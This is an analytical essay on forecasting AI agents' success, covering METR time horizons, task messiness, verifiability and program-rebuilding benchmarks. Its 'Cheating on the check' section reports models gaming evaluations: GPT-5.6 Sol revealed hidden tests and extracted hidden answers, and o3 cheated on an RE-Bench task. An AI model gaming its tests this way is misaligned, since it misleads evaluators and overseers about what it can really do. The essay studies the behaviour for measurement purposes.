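Experiments that remove information are the most revealing, and the one by Huang and colleagues is the best of them because it varies the goal, context and constraints separately. METR's comparison comes second. It holds the agent's work constant, so it is about how success is measured, not how it is achieved. Kosmos comes third because its statements come from the same projects but differ in how much they depend on one another and how easily they can be checked. AstaBench comes fourth because it changes the task, length and scoring together. FrontierScience comes last because it does the same and also states the question throughout.

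Even the best of these experiments differ from research in that a complete version of the task exists, and the agent succeeds by recovering it. A researcher who wonders whether a model can recognise when it is being tested has no complete version to recover and no user who knows the answer. An agent could be very good at asking users what they want and still be bad at deciding what would count as evidence, or the reverse.

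A better experiment would keep the real goal and make the agent work out how to measure its own progress. Jaffe and Sherburn came closest in TasteVal when they withheld the measure of progress. Performance dropped, as the forecast predicts, but they tried this on only four tasks.

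## Once a task's length is known, does its structure add anything?

Open research questions usually take people a long time, and agents fail more often on long tasks of every kind. To show that structure also matters, we would need to find that agents do worse on ill-structured problems than on well-posed ones that take people equally long. The evidence is thin and mixed. A 2025 analysis found that agents did worse on untidy tasks than their length implied, but a more detailed study in 2026 found almost no sign of which features were responsible.

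### A forecast from length alone

METR's method for predicting success from length comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on 170 tasks in software and machine learning, then had each model attempt every task about eight times. The tasks consist of 97 from HCAST, a collection of software problems that take between a minute and 30 hours, seven eight-hour problems from RE-Bench, and 66 single actions that take seconds. A task's length is the average time of the people who succeeded at it, or a researcher's estimate where no such times exist. The chance p that a model succeeds is then

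p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b is a slope that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, then p is 50% for any slope. The formula is a version of item response theory, the statistical method behind many school and admissions tests, which predicts whether a person will answer a question from the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Kwa and colleagues used the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

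Two horizons determine the slope b. At the 80% horizon, (t/h)^b must equal 1/4, because 1/(1 + 1/4) is 80%. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours and its 80% horizon at 3.1 hours, so b is ln 4 / ln(16/3.1), or about 0.85. With this slope, the model has a 91% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 32% chance of completing a 40-hour task, and about a 5% chance of completing a project that would take a person 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

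This example is only illustrative. METR gives 16 hours as a lower bound and calls longer values unreliable. If the true horizon were 32 hours and the slope stayed the same, the chance would be 9%. According to METR, no task in the suite takes people more than 30 hours, so a forecast for 500 hours extends the curve to about 17 times that length.

Results for the older Claude Opus 4.6 show how fragile such a forecast is. Its 50% horizon is about 12 hours, and METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The formula therefore gives it a 10% chance at the 500-hour project, twice the chance of the stronger Mythos Preview, because its success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. The decline is slower partly because Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours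 and the 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours, which lowers the chance at 500 hours to about 2%. Perfect results on very short tasks would thus lower the forecast for the 500-hour project, which is a good reason not to take the exact percentage seriously.

All these estimates are low, however, so failures such as the two rejected papers in the shadow evaluations cannot by themselves show that structure matters. An agent with a 5% chance of succeeding at each of two independent projects will fail at both about 90% of the time. Even if an expert could answer each question in 100 hours, Mythos Preview's figures would give an 18% chance of success per project and a 68% chance of two failures. Length alone therefore predicts that agents will usually fail at open questions that take people months.

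### What length leaves unexplained

Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in success rates across the whole suite, which ranges from tasks of a second to tasks of many hours. The figure is high partly because this range is so wide. Almost any recent model can pick out a shell script from a list of file names, which takes a person three seconds, and most would fail at an eight-hour engineering problem. Among tasks of similar length, other factors can explain more of the variation.

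A residual measures influences other than length. It is the gap between an agent's actual success rate on a task and the rate predicted from the task's length. If the predicted rate is 70% and the agent succeeds in four of eight attempts (50%), it did 20 percentage points worse than predicted.

Residuals cannot capture the full effect of structure, because human time already includes some of it. For example, people might spend six hours of a ten-hour task deciding what to measure, and finish in four hours if they were told. The formula predicts a lower success rate for the ten-hour version, so if vagueness hurts agents exactly as much as it hurts people, the residual is zero. An analysis of residuals therefore tests only whether a lack of structure hurts agents more than it hurts people. That is the right test for a practical forecast only if someone already knows how long the task would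 take a person, which is hard to estimate for an open research question.

Something besides a task's recorded length affects how well different models do on it. Kwa and colleagues found that pairs of models had an average correlation of 0.71 between their success rates on individual tasks. After they adjusted for length, the correlation was still 0.38, so different models tended to do better or worse than length would predict on the same tasks.

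Shared structure could cause this, but so could errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within about a factor of four. Suppose a task really takes people one hour but METR has recorded it as three. A model with a three-hour horizon and a slope of 0.85 would be predicted to succeed 50% of the time, but it should succeed 72% of the time on a one-hour task. It would then appear to beat its length forecast by 22 percentage points, and other models would also beat theirs, even though the task's structure is not unusual.

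### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues looked for one such influence by rating the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 messiness factors. A task's messiness score was the number of factors present. Some factors are close to Simon's idea of an ill-structured problem. For example, the instructions may omit part of the scoring rule in a way that leaves the best course of action uncertain, or the agent may have no ready-made way to check its answer. Another is whether an early mistake could permanently lower the achievable score, which resembles Rittel and Webber's claim that every attempt at a wicked problem counts. Others, such as competing against another program or coordinating several processes in real time, have little to do with how well defined the problem is.

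The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. On HCAST, each additional point was associated with a drop of about 8 percentage points in success rate, relative to what the task's length predicted (regression coefficient −0.081). Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success rate that length did not explain (R² = 0.251). This is the best evidence that structure, or something related to it, adds to a forecast based on length.

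The effect of messiness may be smaller than it looks. Kwa and colleagues chose factors that they expected to make tasks harder for the models of the time. They warn that this selection could exaggerate the relationship, and that adjustments based on messiness may work less well for much later models. Errors in the human times could also exaggerate the relationship. Messier tasks tended to be longer, so if two tasks have the same recorded length, the messier one probably has the greater true length. Messiness would then predict failure even if it didn't itself make tasks harder.

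The result is also hard to extend to research. Kwa and colleagues say that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, which is higher than any task in their data. If each point above the average kept lowering the success rate by 8.1 percentage points, the rate for a research paper would fall by 47 to 96 points. Drops that large mainly show that the linear trend cannot continue that far.

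AI agents did not improve more slowly on messier tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, their success rate rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. Kwa and colleagues also found no sign that progress on the messier half was levelling off.

Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of METR's tasks. He argues that these tasks best represent real software work and that METR should have made this figure its main result. METR had not commented on the article when it was published. One reader replied that METR's graph clearly contains some information, and that critics should state exactly how far they expect the trend to carry over to other work.

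Witkin is right that an average over tidy tasks overstates how well models do on messy ones. But the 30% figure does not separate messiness from length, because the suite has very few short tasks with a high messiness score. It also describes models released up to the spring of 2025, and the best models have improved greatly since then. Models could also do worse on messy tasks but improve on them just as fast. If messiness cut a model's horizon to a quarter of its usual length, and horizons doubled every seven months (the long-run rate that Kwa and colleagues found), models would reach any given horizon on messy tasks 14 months later than on tidy ones.

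A small experiment in the same paper suggests that untidiness can affect people and models in opposite ways. The original task was to find a fact in a particular report among nested folders. The messier version gave the files and folders meaningless names and didn't name the report in the instructions. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%, which neither length nor messiness would have predicted. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly those words, found nothing because the file used the name "ARA report", and guessed. When the instructions didn't name the report, it searched more widely. However, this is only one task, and if the hundred or so runs were split evenly between the versions, chance could explain the difference.

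### Which features matter?

A total messiness score does not show which features make a task harder than its length suggests. In 2026, a researcher used METR's data to test about 25 features separately, to try to explain why agents are much better at some tasks than at others of similar length.

The researcher had GPT-5.4 enter the working environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task, with the same tools an agent would have, and rate the task's features. Most ratings were yes or no. They covered whether the agent could easily check its exact score, whether it could improve the score in small steps, whether it would likely have to abandon a half-working approach, whether it was free to choose the overall design, and whether known approaches were enough. The researcher refined the rating instructions on a small subset of tasks before running the full analysis, and left out METR's seconds-long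 tasks because recent models nearly always pass them.

The outcome was each task's average residual across four models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex from OpenAI and Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 from Anthropic. Three metrics measured how well a feature predicted this residual. The first was the correlation between the feature and the residual. The second was the difference in average residual between tasks with the feature and tasks without it. The third was how often the feature correctly predicted whether the models would do better or worse than expected, excluding tasks with residuals close to zero.

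Before looking at the full results, the researcher recorded three features as the most promising. One marked tasks that have a usable measure of progress and need no new ideas. It was based on Ryan Greenblatt's claim that agents do best on easily checked software tasks that need little novel thinking. Another marked tasks that an agent could solve by improving step by step with known methods or by following a familiar recipe. All three effects were small and uncertain, and one was the opposite of what was predicted.

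The wider set of features did little better. Only one, whether an agent could solve the task with approaches it already knew, had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. That effect was barely significant and appeared on only one of the three metrics.

How to interpret that result depends on the number of features tested. If 25 features have no effect and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, at least one will pass about 72% of the time, assuming the tests are independent. The study used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving a threshold of 0.2% for 25 features. This makes false discoveries rare but small real effects easy to miss, especially when the features overlap, as these did. The correction counted one test per feature, although the study judged each feature on three metrics, so a feature that only just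 passes on one metric is weak evidence.

Even if the effect is real, it gives little support to the old categories. A task can have an exact goal and test and still require a new approach, as the hardest of Erdős's conjectures may. An ill-structured request, such as "find something interesting in these sales figures", may need only standard methods. Whether known approaches are enough depends more on what the solver knows than on how precisely the problem is stated.

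The study also had little chance of finding an effect of open-endedness, because METR's suite consists almost entirely of tasks that a program can grade. Each of these tasks has a fixed scoring rule, so the suite lacks the least structured problems. If 5 of 160 tasks were truly open-ended and residuals typically varied by 30 percentage points, the estimated effect of open-endedness would have a margin of error of about 27 points. If half the tasks were open-ended, the margin would be about 9 points. If none were, no analysis of the suite could estimate the effect.

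The researcher suggests several other reasons for the weak results. GPT-5.4 may have misjudged some features, and yes-or-no ratings discard information. A run scores zero if the model cheated, even if it could have solved the task honestly. The human times are noisy, and the logistic curve may fit poorly. The researcher still believes agents are much better at some kinds of task than others, and guesses that this depends mainly on how closely a task resembles those used in training and whether a solution can be improved in small steps.

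The 2025 and 2026 analyses may not conflict, because many weak factors can have a detectable effect when combined even if none is detectable alone. The 2025 result's R² of 0.251 is a correlation of about 0.5. If 16 independent factors contributed equally to it, each would have a correlation of only about 0.13 (0.5/√16). With the roughly 160 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in METR's current suite, a correlation would need to be about 0.23 to pass a one-sided test corrected for 25 features. The 2026 study could therefore have missed all the factors behind the 2025 result. Alternatively, newer models may be less affected by messiness. Recalculating the effect of the 2025 messiness scores with the four newer models would be a direct check.

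### Where length predicts poorly

Task length is a poor guide to whether agents will succeed in some kinds of work. The largest known gap is between software and visual computer use, in which an agent operates programs by viewing the screen and moving a mouse. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter.

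A model might have a 100-minute horizon in software and a two-minute horizon in computer use. With a slope of 0.87, about the average on METR's own tasks, the formula gives it an 88% chance of completing a ten-minute task in software and a 20% chance in computer use. Computer-use tasks are often quite well defined, so a lack of structure is unlikely to explain the gap. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the benchmarks, reports that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined.

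This gap may have changed in size. Horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software, and in 2025 Epoch AI expected agents to come close to the maximum score on OSWorld by the end of the year. But other physical and visual tasks show similar differences. In a piece for METR, one of the main contributors to its original paper mentions an estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

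Extrapolating from chess would have led to the opposite error. Epoch AI reports a rough calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that the chess programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or even days. Anyone who applied those horizons to other work would have expected far too much of computers at the time.

In some domains, length barely predicts success. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, each with the price the client paid. Higher prices should roughly reflect more hours of work, but METR found no significant relationship between a job's price and o1's success. Price may be a bad measure of length, or length may matter less for these jobs. The contributor to METR's paper later wrote that he still did not know the reason.

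Questions about videos show a similar pattern. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the odds of failure had doubled with every doubling of length, success on the longer videos would have been far lower. A video's length differs from the time a person would need, since people can skip ahead, and METR suspects that questions about longer videos don't take proportionally more steps to answer. This suggests that length predicts success best when longer tasks contain more steps that all have to go right. The number of dependent steps is also part of a problem's structure, though it doesn't define any of the three old categories.

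A task's measured length also depends on whose time is used. In tests on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' success matched what the contractors' times predicted. Witkin objects that METR's human times come from too few people, mostly recruited through its staff's contacts, and that hourly pay gave them a reason to work slowly. If all the times were too long by the same factor, forecasts within the suite would not change, because t and h would grow together. But errors that differ from task to task would make length a worse predictor. Mixing specialists' and newcomers' times would also distort the forecast. If a specialist needs 500 hours and a skilled newcomer would take five times as long, Mythos Preview's chance at the project falls from 5% to little more than 1%.

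Horizons on real research inside AI companies may also be much shorter than those on METR's tasks. In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam estimated an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes from OpenAI's results on its own research tasks. That is roughly a twelfth of METR's figure for Mythos Preview, but the two figures come from different models, and an outsider's reading of a company's results is uncertain. Naam's estimate could still be consistent with OpenAI's later claim that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. With a slope of 0.6, close to that of Opus 4.6, an 80% horizon of 15 minutes implies a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours. Real research tasks may be less structured than METR's, but they also require knowledge of a company's code and earlier experiments, so the difference can't be attributed to structure alone.

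Most months-long projects also involve other people, whereas every task in METR's suite is self-contained. METR points out that it is unclear whether an agent with a three-year horizon should be able to replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who works alone, and the formula would give the same answer for both.

### Predicting success from a task's demands

Another approach is to rate what each task demands of a solver and predict success from the ratings. Zhou and colleagues did this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Their collection, ADeLe, contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, with each question rated for 18 kinds of reasoning and knowledge, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). A rating of 0 means that a question makes little or no demand of that kind, and a rating above 5 means that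 it demands more than the scale's hardest example. Zhou and colleagues trained a program on the ratings to predict whether a model will answer correctly, and they report that it also predicts well on tasks and benchmarks it has not seen. But ADeLe consists of written questions, so it provides little evidence of how an agent will fare over days of work.

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, April 2026) applied a similar idea to coding agents. A language model rated each task on 15 features, including how easy a solution was to verify and how much specialist knowledge the task required. A second program used the ratings to estimate the task's difficulty, then predicted whether an agent would succeed from that estimate and the agent's known ability.

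Ge and colleagues scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen successful attempt as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives results for tasks kept out of the training data. The first column of scores is for predictions based only on each agent's average success rate. The last column gives the upper limit for this method, which they obtained by including the results it was supposed to predict.

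| Benchmark | Agent's average only | With ratings of the problem statement | With ratings of the statement, code, tests and solution | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (bug reports and feature requests) | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.845 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software problems) | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.918 |
| GSO (making programs faster) | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.774 | 0.916 |
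| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.799 | 0.932 |

The ratings clearly help, but some rely on information that nobody has before the work begins. With the problem statement alone, which is closest to what someone would know about a new research question, there was a gain of about 0.06 or 0.07 on three benchmarks and no gain on GSO. Predictions also got worse on an entirely new benchmark. The judge model's ratings gave an AUC of 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, compared with 0.571 and 0.637 from the models' average success rates.

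A larger study, *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026), used measurements instead of ratings. It covered 45,769 software problems that an agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted up to eight times each. Al-Haque and Johnson calculated 54 features of the correct solution, the surrounding code and the wording of the request, and used them to predict whether the agent would succeed at least once.

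All the features together gave an AUC of 0.863 on held-out tasks. Features of the solution alone gave 0.846, and features of the surrounding code alone gave 0.839. The wording of the request alone gave only 0.599, and adding it to the other two groups raised the AUC from 0.861 to 0.863. The most important features were the number of lines the solution deleted, the number of separate places it changed and the distance between them. Al-Haque and Johnson conclude that a task's difficulty is encoded in its structure, but they use "structure" to mean the size and layout of the code and the required change. A large, scattered change would also take a person longer, so these features may predict success partly because they reflect the task's length.

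The 0.863 would probably be lower for projects that were not in the training data. Al-Haque and Johnson split the data by task, so tasks from the same project could appear in both the training and test sets. The number of files and folders can almost identify a project, so the predictor may have learned which projects were difficult for the agent without learning what made them difficult.

The weak result for wording is not good evidence that clarity is unimportant either. The wording features measured grammatical signs of possible ambiguity, such as pronouns that could refer to several nouns. A grammatically clear request can still leave out the goal, and Huang and colleagues found that removing the goal greatly reduced performance. Wording seemed to matter more for moderately difficult tasks. At least one wording feature was among the five strongest influences on the prediction for 70.3%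 of them, compared with 6.8% of the hardest tasks. But this is partly because the other influences on the moderately difficult tasks were weak or cancelled out, so a small influence could rank higher.

Neither study's main analysis included human time as a predictor, so neither shows whether task features improve predictions once length is known. They might add very little. Ge and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2026), who found that a task's difficulty for models rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Settling the question requires testing on unseen tasks whether structure improves a forecast based on human time, as section one describes. The 2025 messiness analysis came closest, but it measured how well messiness fitted results on the tasks it studied, not how well it predicted results on new ones.

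### Can raters agree about structure?

Such a test also needs consistent ratings. In the 2025 analysis, two contractors and one researcher rated the messiness factors, but Kwa and colleagues do not seem to report how often the raters agreed. Some of the definitions leave a lot to judgment. For the factor about irreversible mistakes, for example, the rater has to decide whether a person from the bottom fifth of those with relevant experience would have more than a 20% chance of doing permanent damage in the first half of the task.

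In the same paper, contractors' scores for fixes to METR's software correlated with each other at only 50–60%, while scores from people who maintained the software correlated at 88–91%. If ratings of structure follow the same pattern, specialists who know a problem well may rate its structure much more consistently than hired raters.

The 2026 residual study relied on a single model, GPT-5.4, for its ratings. The researcher checked some of them and found them reasonable, but also found that some definitions were vague and that judging a rating took detailed knowledge of the task. Using one model avoids disagreement between raters, but the model could still make the same mistake throughout. Al-Haque and Johnson's calculated features are perfectly repeatable, but they leave out most of what Simon meant by structure.

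Unreliable ratings make a real effect look weaker. Suppose open-endedness has a true correlation of 0.3 with residuals, and the ratings correlate at 0.7 with the tasks' actual open-endedness. If the rating errors are random, the observed correlation will be about 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7), just under the roughly 0.23 that a study the size of the 2026 one would need to detect the effect. With perfect ratings, the same study would probably have detected it.

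## Does ease of checking predict success better?

Many AI researchers think agents do best where answers are easy to check. Willison (2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who called verifiability the "most predictive feature" of what a neural network can learn to do. If he is right, verifiability might explain some of the differences in agents' success that task length doesn't. The best evidence comes from software, where agents have finished projects that, judging by length alone, they were unlikely to finish. But agents also fail at many problems with perfect tests, so ease of checking can't be the whole explanation.

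### From a general law to an estimate

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (July 2025), began by observing that checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. A sudoku takes a while to solve, but anyone can quickly check a finished grid. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and testing a new diet takes years, even though inventing one takes only a moment.

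Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train an AI system to solve it. He lists five conditions for a task to be verifiable in this sense:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
5. It is easy to rank different solutions to the same problem.

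People can sometimes make a task easy to check, for example by writing an answer key for a competition problem or a thorough set of tests for a program.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI systems have solved most of them. But he notes that a benchmark without the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, so the record may only show that AI systems eventually solve most of what people measure. The law is also hard to refute because it covers only solvable problems, so a defender can always say that a problem that stays unsolved was impossible.

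Ryan Greenblatt made a more specific claim about software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no ideas beyond those already on the internet. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), he estimated that the public models of 1 March 2026 had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks. The estimate assumes a good scaffold and a budget roughly equal to what a person would cost. He thought the horizon was much shorter at a 90% success rate.

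Greenblatt estimated that the horizon on these tasks was about 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, and thought more than 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about 4. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, so a factor of 20 would give it 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. He thought horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were a half to a third as long as on METR's suite.

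### The demonstrations and the objections

The estimate rests largely on demonstrations, including some of Greenblatt's own. His agents worked on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 person-years, and he judged that they did the equivalent of 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result rivalled a large closed-source program in some respects but had bugs and missing features. The other was mostly worse than the best open-source alternative. Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing guidance and sometimes had to remind the agents of their priorities or tell them to keep going. He did not name the projects, so outsiders can't check his assessment.

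He also cited results in computer security and a C compiler that Claude had written almost entirely by itself. A C compiler is a program that turns code written in C into machine instructions. One reader objected that Claude's compiler covered only the easy parts of the job and was over 100,000 times slower than an established one. If so, the compiler passed its tests but lacked qualities that its users would care about.

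Another reader questioned what the horizon measures. In a January note, METR (2026) defined it as the amount of serial human labour (work that has to be done one step after another) that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. The reader argued that rebuilding an existing program may not need months of such work, because a large team could do it even if each member stayed only a few days. A newcomer could pick one failing test, see how the original program behaves, and fix the copy without breaking anything else. By that measure, the horizon might be only a few days or a week.

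On this view, agents do well mainly because the work divides into small pieces. Greenblatt broadly agreed, but replied that agents could have a large effect even if they had to work in small pieces. The two explanations also overlap, since the tests allow a newcomer to change the program safely.

### How checks help in training and at work

Easy checking can help both when a company trains a model and when the model works on a task. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Karpathy compares this to practice, which requires that the model can start again, make many attempts and get rewarded for success.

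Practice helps only if the model sometimes succeeds. Suppose it makes eight attempts at each task. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the model will succeed at least once on about 57% of the tasks (1 − 0.9⁸). If the chance is one in 1,000, that falls to less than 1% of the tasks, however good the check is.

A check lets the agent find and repair its own mistakes as it works. Greenblatt describes agents that write tests, then improve the program until it passes them. Suppose a project has 100 steps, and at each step the agent has a 5% chance of making a mistake that would ruin the result. Without checks, it will complete only 0.6% of such projects (0.95¹⁰⁰). If it catches and repairs 98% of its mistakes, the risk falls to 0.1% per step, and it will complete about 90%. Length then matters much less, which is why Greenblatt expects horizons on tasks with such checks to grow at an accelerating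 rate.

Some checks help only in training. In a blog post, Kim separates problems that the solver can check, such as a coding task with its own test cases, from problems that require privileged information to check, such as a mathematics question with an answer key. A company can use the key to train a model, but the model will not have one for new questions.

Greenblatt thinks agents do far better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks only their developers can check. When agents can't check their work, he thinks it matters much less whether the developers can. This would mean that self-correction helps more than training does, but this is his impression, and he gives no figures. TasteVal offers slight support, since two models did worse without any change in their training when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the measure of progress, but the drops were not statistically significant.

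Which explanation is right matters for forecasting. If agents do better on easily checked problems mainly because they can correct their own mistakes, people can make a new problem easier for an existing agent by writing a good test. If the main reason is training, a new test will help little until a company has trained a model on similar problems.

### Rebuilding whole programs

The benchmark closest to Greenblatt's description is *MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with METR. The agent must rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can read the documentation, run the original program with any input, and score its version against visible tests. To pass, its version must produce exactly the same output as the original in every test. Epoch AI hides 34% of the tests on average, so an agent can't pass by memorising the right outputs.

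Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the same job would take an engineer without AI help between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which strictly counts as a failure, although Epoch AI considers them near-perfect. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, but every model failed on the most complex programs. One run on a very large program took 19 days and cost $2,600.

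These results are much better than length alone predicts. According to one of the benchmark's developers, the older Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt almost every program up to gotree's size. Epoch AI estimates that gotree would take a person 80 to 680 hours, assuming 40-hour weeks. With METR's figures for Opus 4.6, the formula from the last section gives the model a 24% chance of completing an 80-hour task and an 8% chance of completing a 680-hour one. The comparison is rough because the human times are estimates and many of the other programs are smaller than gotree.

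METR has suggested two explanations for the gap between MirrorCode and its own suite. MirrorCode's tasks come with a precise specification that the agent can check its work against, and AI companies may already train their models on similar tasks. These explanations are hard to separate, because a company can train a model on almost any task that a program can grade. Running the same model with and without the visible tests would keep its training constant, so any drop in performance would show how much the tests help during the work. Epoch AI has agents write most of the programs on its leaderboard in both Go and Ada, a much rarer language. If models did far worse in Ada, it would suggest that familiarity from training matters a lot.

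Memorisation is another possible explanation, since the original programs are open source and the models have probably seen their code. Epoch AI checked for signs that the models had memorised each program. Agents rebuilt several programs without such signs and failed on others with them, so memorisation is probably not the main cause, though it may have contributed.

Results were very different on a similar benchmark, ProgramBench, where none of nine models fully solved any of the 200 tasks. The tasks range from small tools to huge programs such as the video software FFmpeg. One of MirrorCode's developers suspects that ProgramBench did not bring out the models' full abilities, or that some of its tasks were impossible under the rules. If a task leaves out information the agent needs, an exact test will detect the failure but may not help the agent avoid it.

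### Checkable problems that agents fail

Erdős's open problems are the clearest case where models mostly fail even though their answers can be checked perfectly. A computer can verify any proposed Lean proof, yet the best model solved only 2 of 68 problems in Epoch AI's fixed test. Wei could reply that the problems don't meet his fifth condition, because an almost complete proof gets no credit, but they may also require ideas that the models can't produce.

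One of Greenblatt's own experiments suggests that ideas matter even when the score rises gradually. He gave his agents an easily checked AI research task in which they had to improve something that people had already optimised well. They made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week, perhaps a tenth or less of what he thought they achieved on the two software projects. They mostly made small adjustments, and were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. This was a single task, but the result matches the NanoGPT speedrun, where agents also gained little on a record that people had already worked hard to improve.

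Greenblatt also thinks that some software is hard to build in small steps even if the finished program is easy to test. His examples are systems that run many processes at once and programs that depend on complicated algorithms. A failed test is most useful when the agent can see what to fix and fix it without redesigning everything else.

The shadow evaluations show the same problem where the check is less exact. The agents' own reviewer was fairly good at recognising bad papers, but the agents didn't use it to design better experiments.

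The study of residuals also found no significant effect of checkability in the expected direction. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a program can grade almost every task in METR's suite.

Greenblatt doesn't think most AI research fits his description. The parts that fit include writing an efficient version of a precisely specified experiment, building internal tools, and testing prompts on a good, cheap benchmark. Most other machine-learning research requires either expensive experiments or good judgment about what to test and what the results mean.

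### Cheating on the check

A check can be easy to run but unreliable. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

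The model's horizon depended mostly on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, which is as large as the gap Greenblatt reports between easily checked tasks and METR's suite. None of the three values is a good measure of ability. Counting cheating as failure gives the model no credit for tasks it could have solved without cheating, counting it as success gives credit for tasks the model may not be able to solve, and leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the values robust, and judged from other benchmarks and the long-term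 trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

How often a model cheats also depends on its instructions. In a small replication of an earlier METR finding, a model judge concluded that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in all ten runs of one RE-Bench task. Clearer instructions did not help, but adding a different instruction reduced the rate to three in ten.

Even without deliberate cheating, a flawed test becomes less useful as problems get harder. Suppose a test passes every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones, and the agent submits the first attempt that passes. The submission will be correct about 69% of the time if 10% of the agent's attempts are correct, but only 17% of the time if 1% are. A test that works well on easy problems can therefore mislead the agent, or anyone measuring its success, on problems it can barely solve.

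Careful design can make cheating much harder. MirrorCode scores the agent's code in a separate environment that does not contain the original program. When Epoch AI told agents to try to cheat, none succeeded. A forecast based on verifiability should therefore consider how well a check resists cheating, as well as how quickly it runs.

### Can better models make a task checkable?

In August 2026, a researcher argued that a task may look uncheckable only because current models are so bad at it. To illustrate, the researcher asked 12 models, released over about three years, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper. In that paper, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debates between AI systems as a way for people to supervise them.

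In the experiment, a judge program learns to recognise handwritten digits from only six visible pixels. Two players then take turns revealing pixels of a picture, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. A search program chooses the players' moves by exploring possible continuations of the game. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each of a model's three attempts met.

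GPT-3 soon got lost. GPT-4 Turbo often left the hardest parts as empty placeholders. o1 was the first to build a real search and debate, in one of its three attempts. The code from GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly correct but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the two opponents cooperate. Most attempts from GPT-5 onwards substantially reproduced the experiment, including all three of GPT-5.6's.

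The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but nearly every attempt before GPT-5 failed when judged only as right or wrong, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Small gains on each requirement can produce such a jump. If a model meets each of 14 requirements 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all of them in about 4% of attempts. Raising the rate for each requirement to 95% increases that to about 49%.

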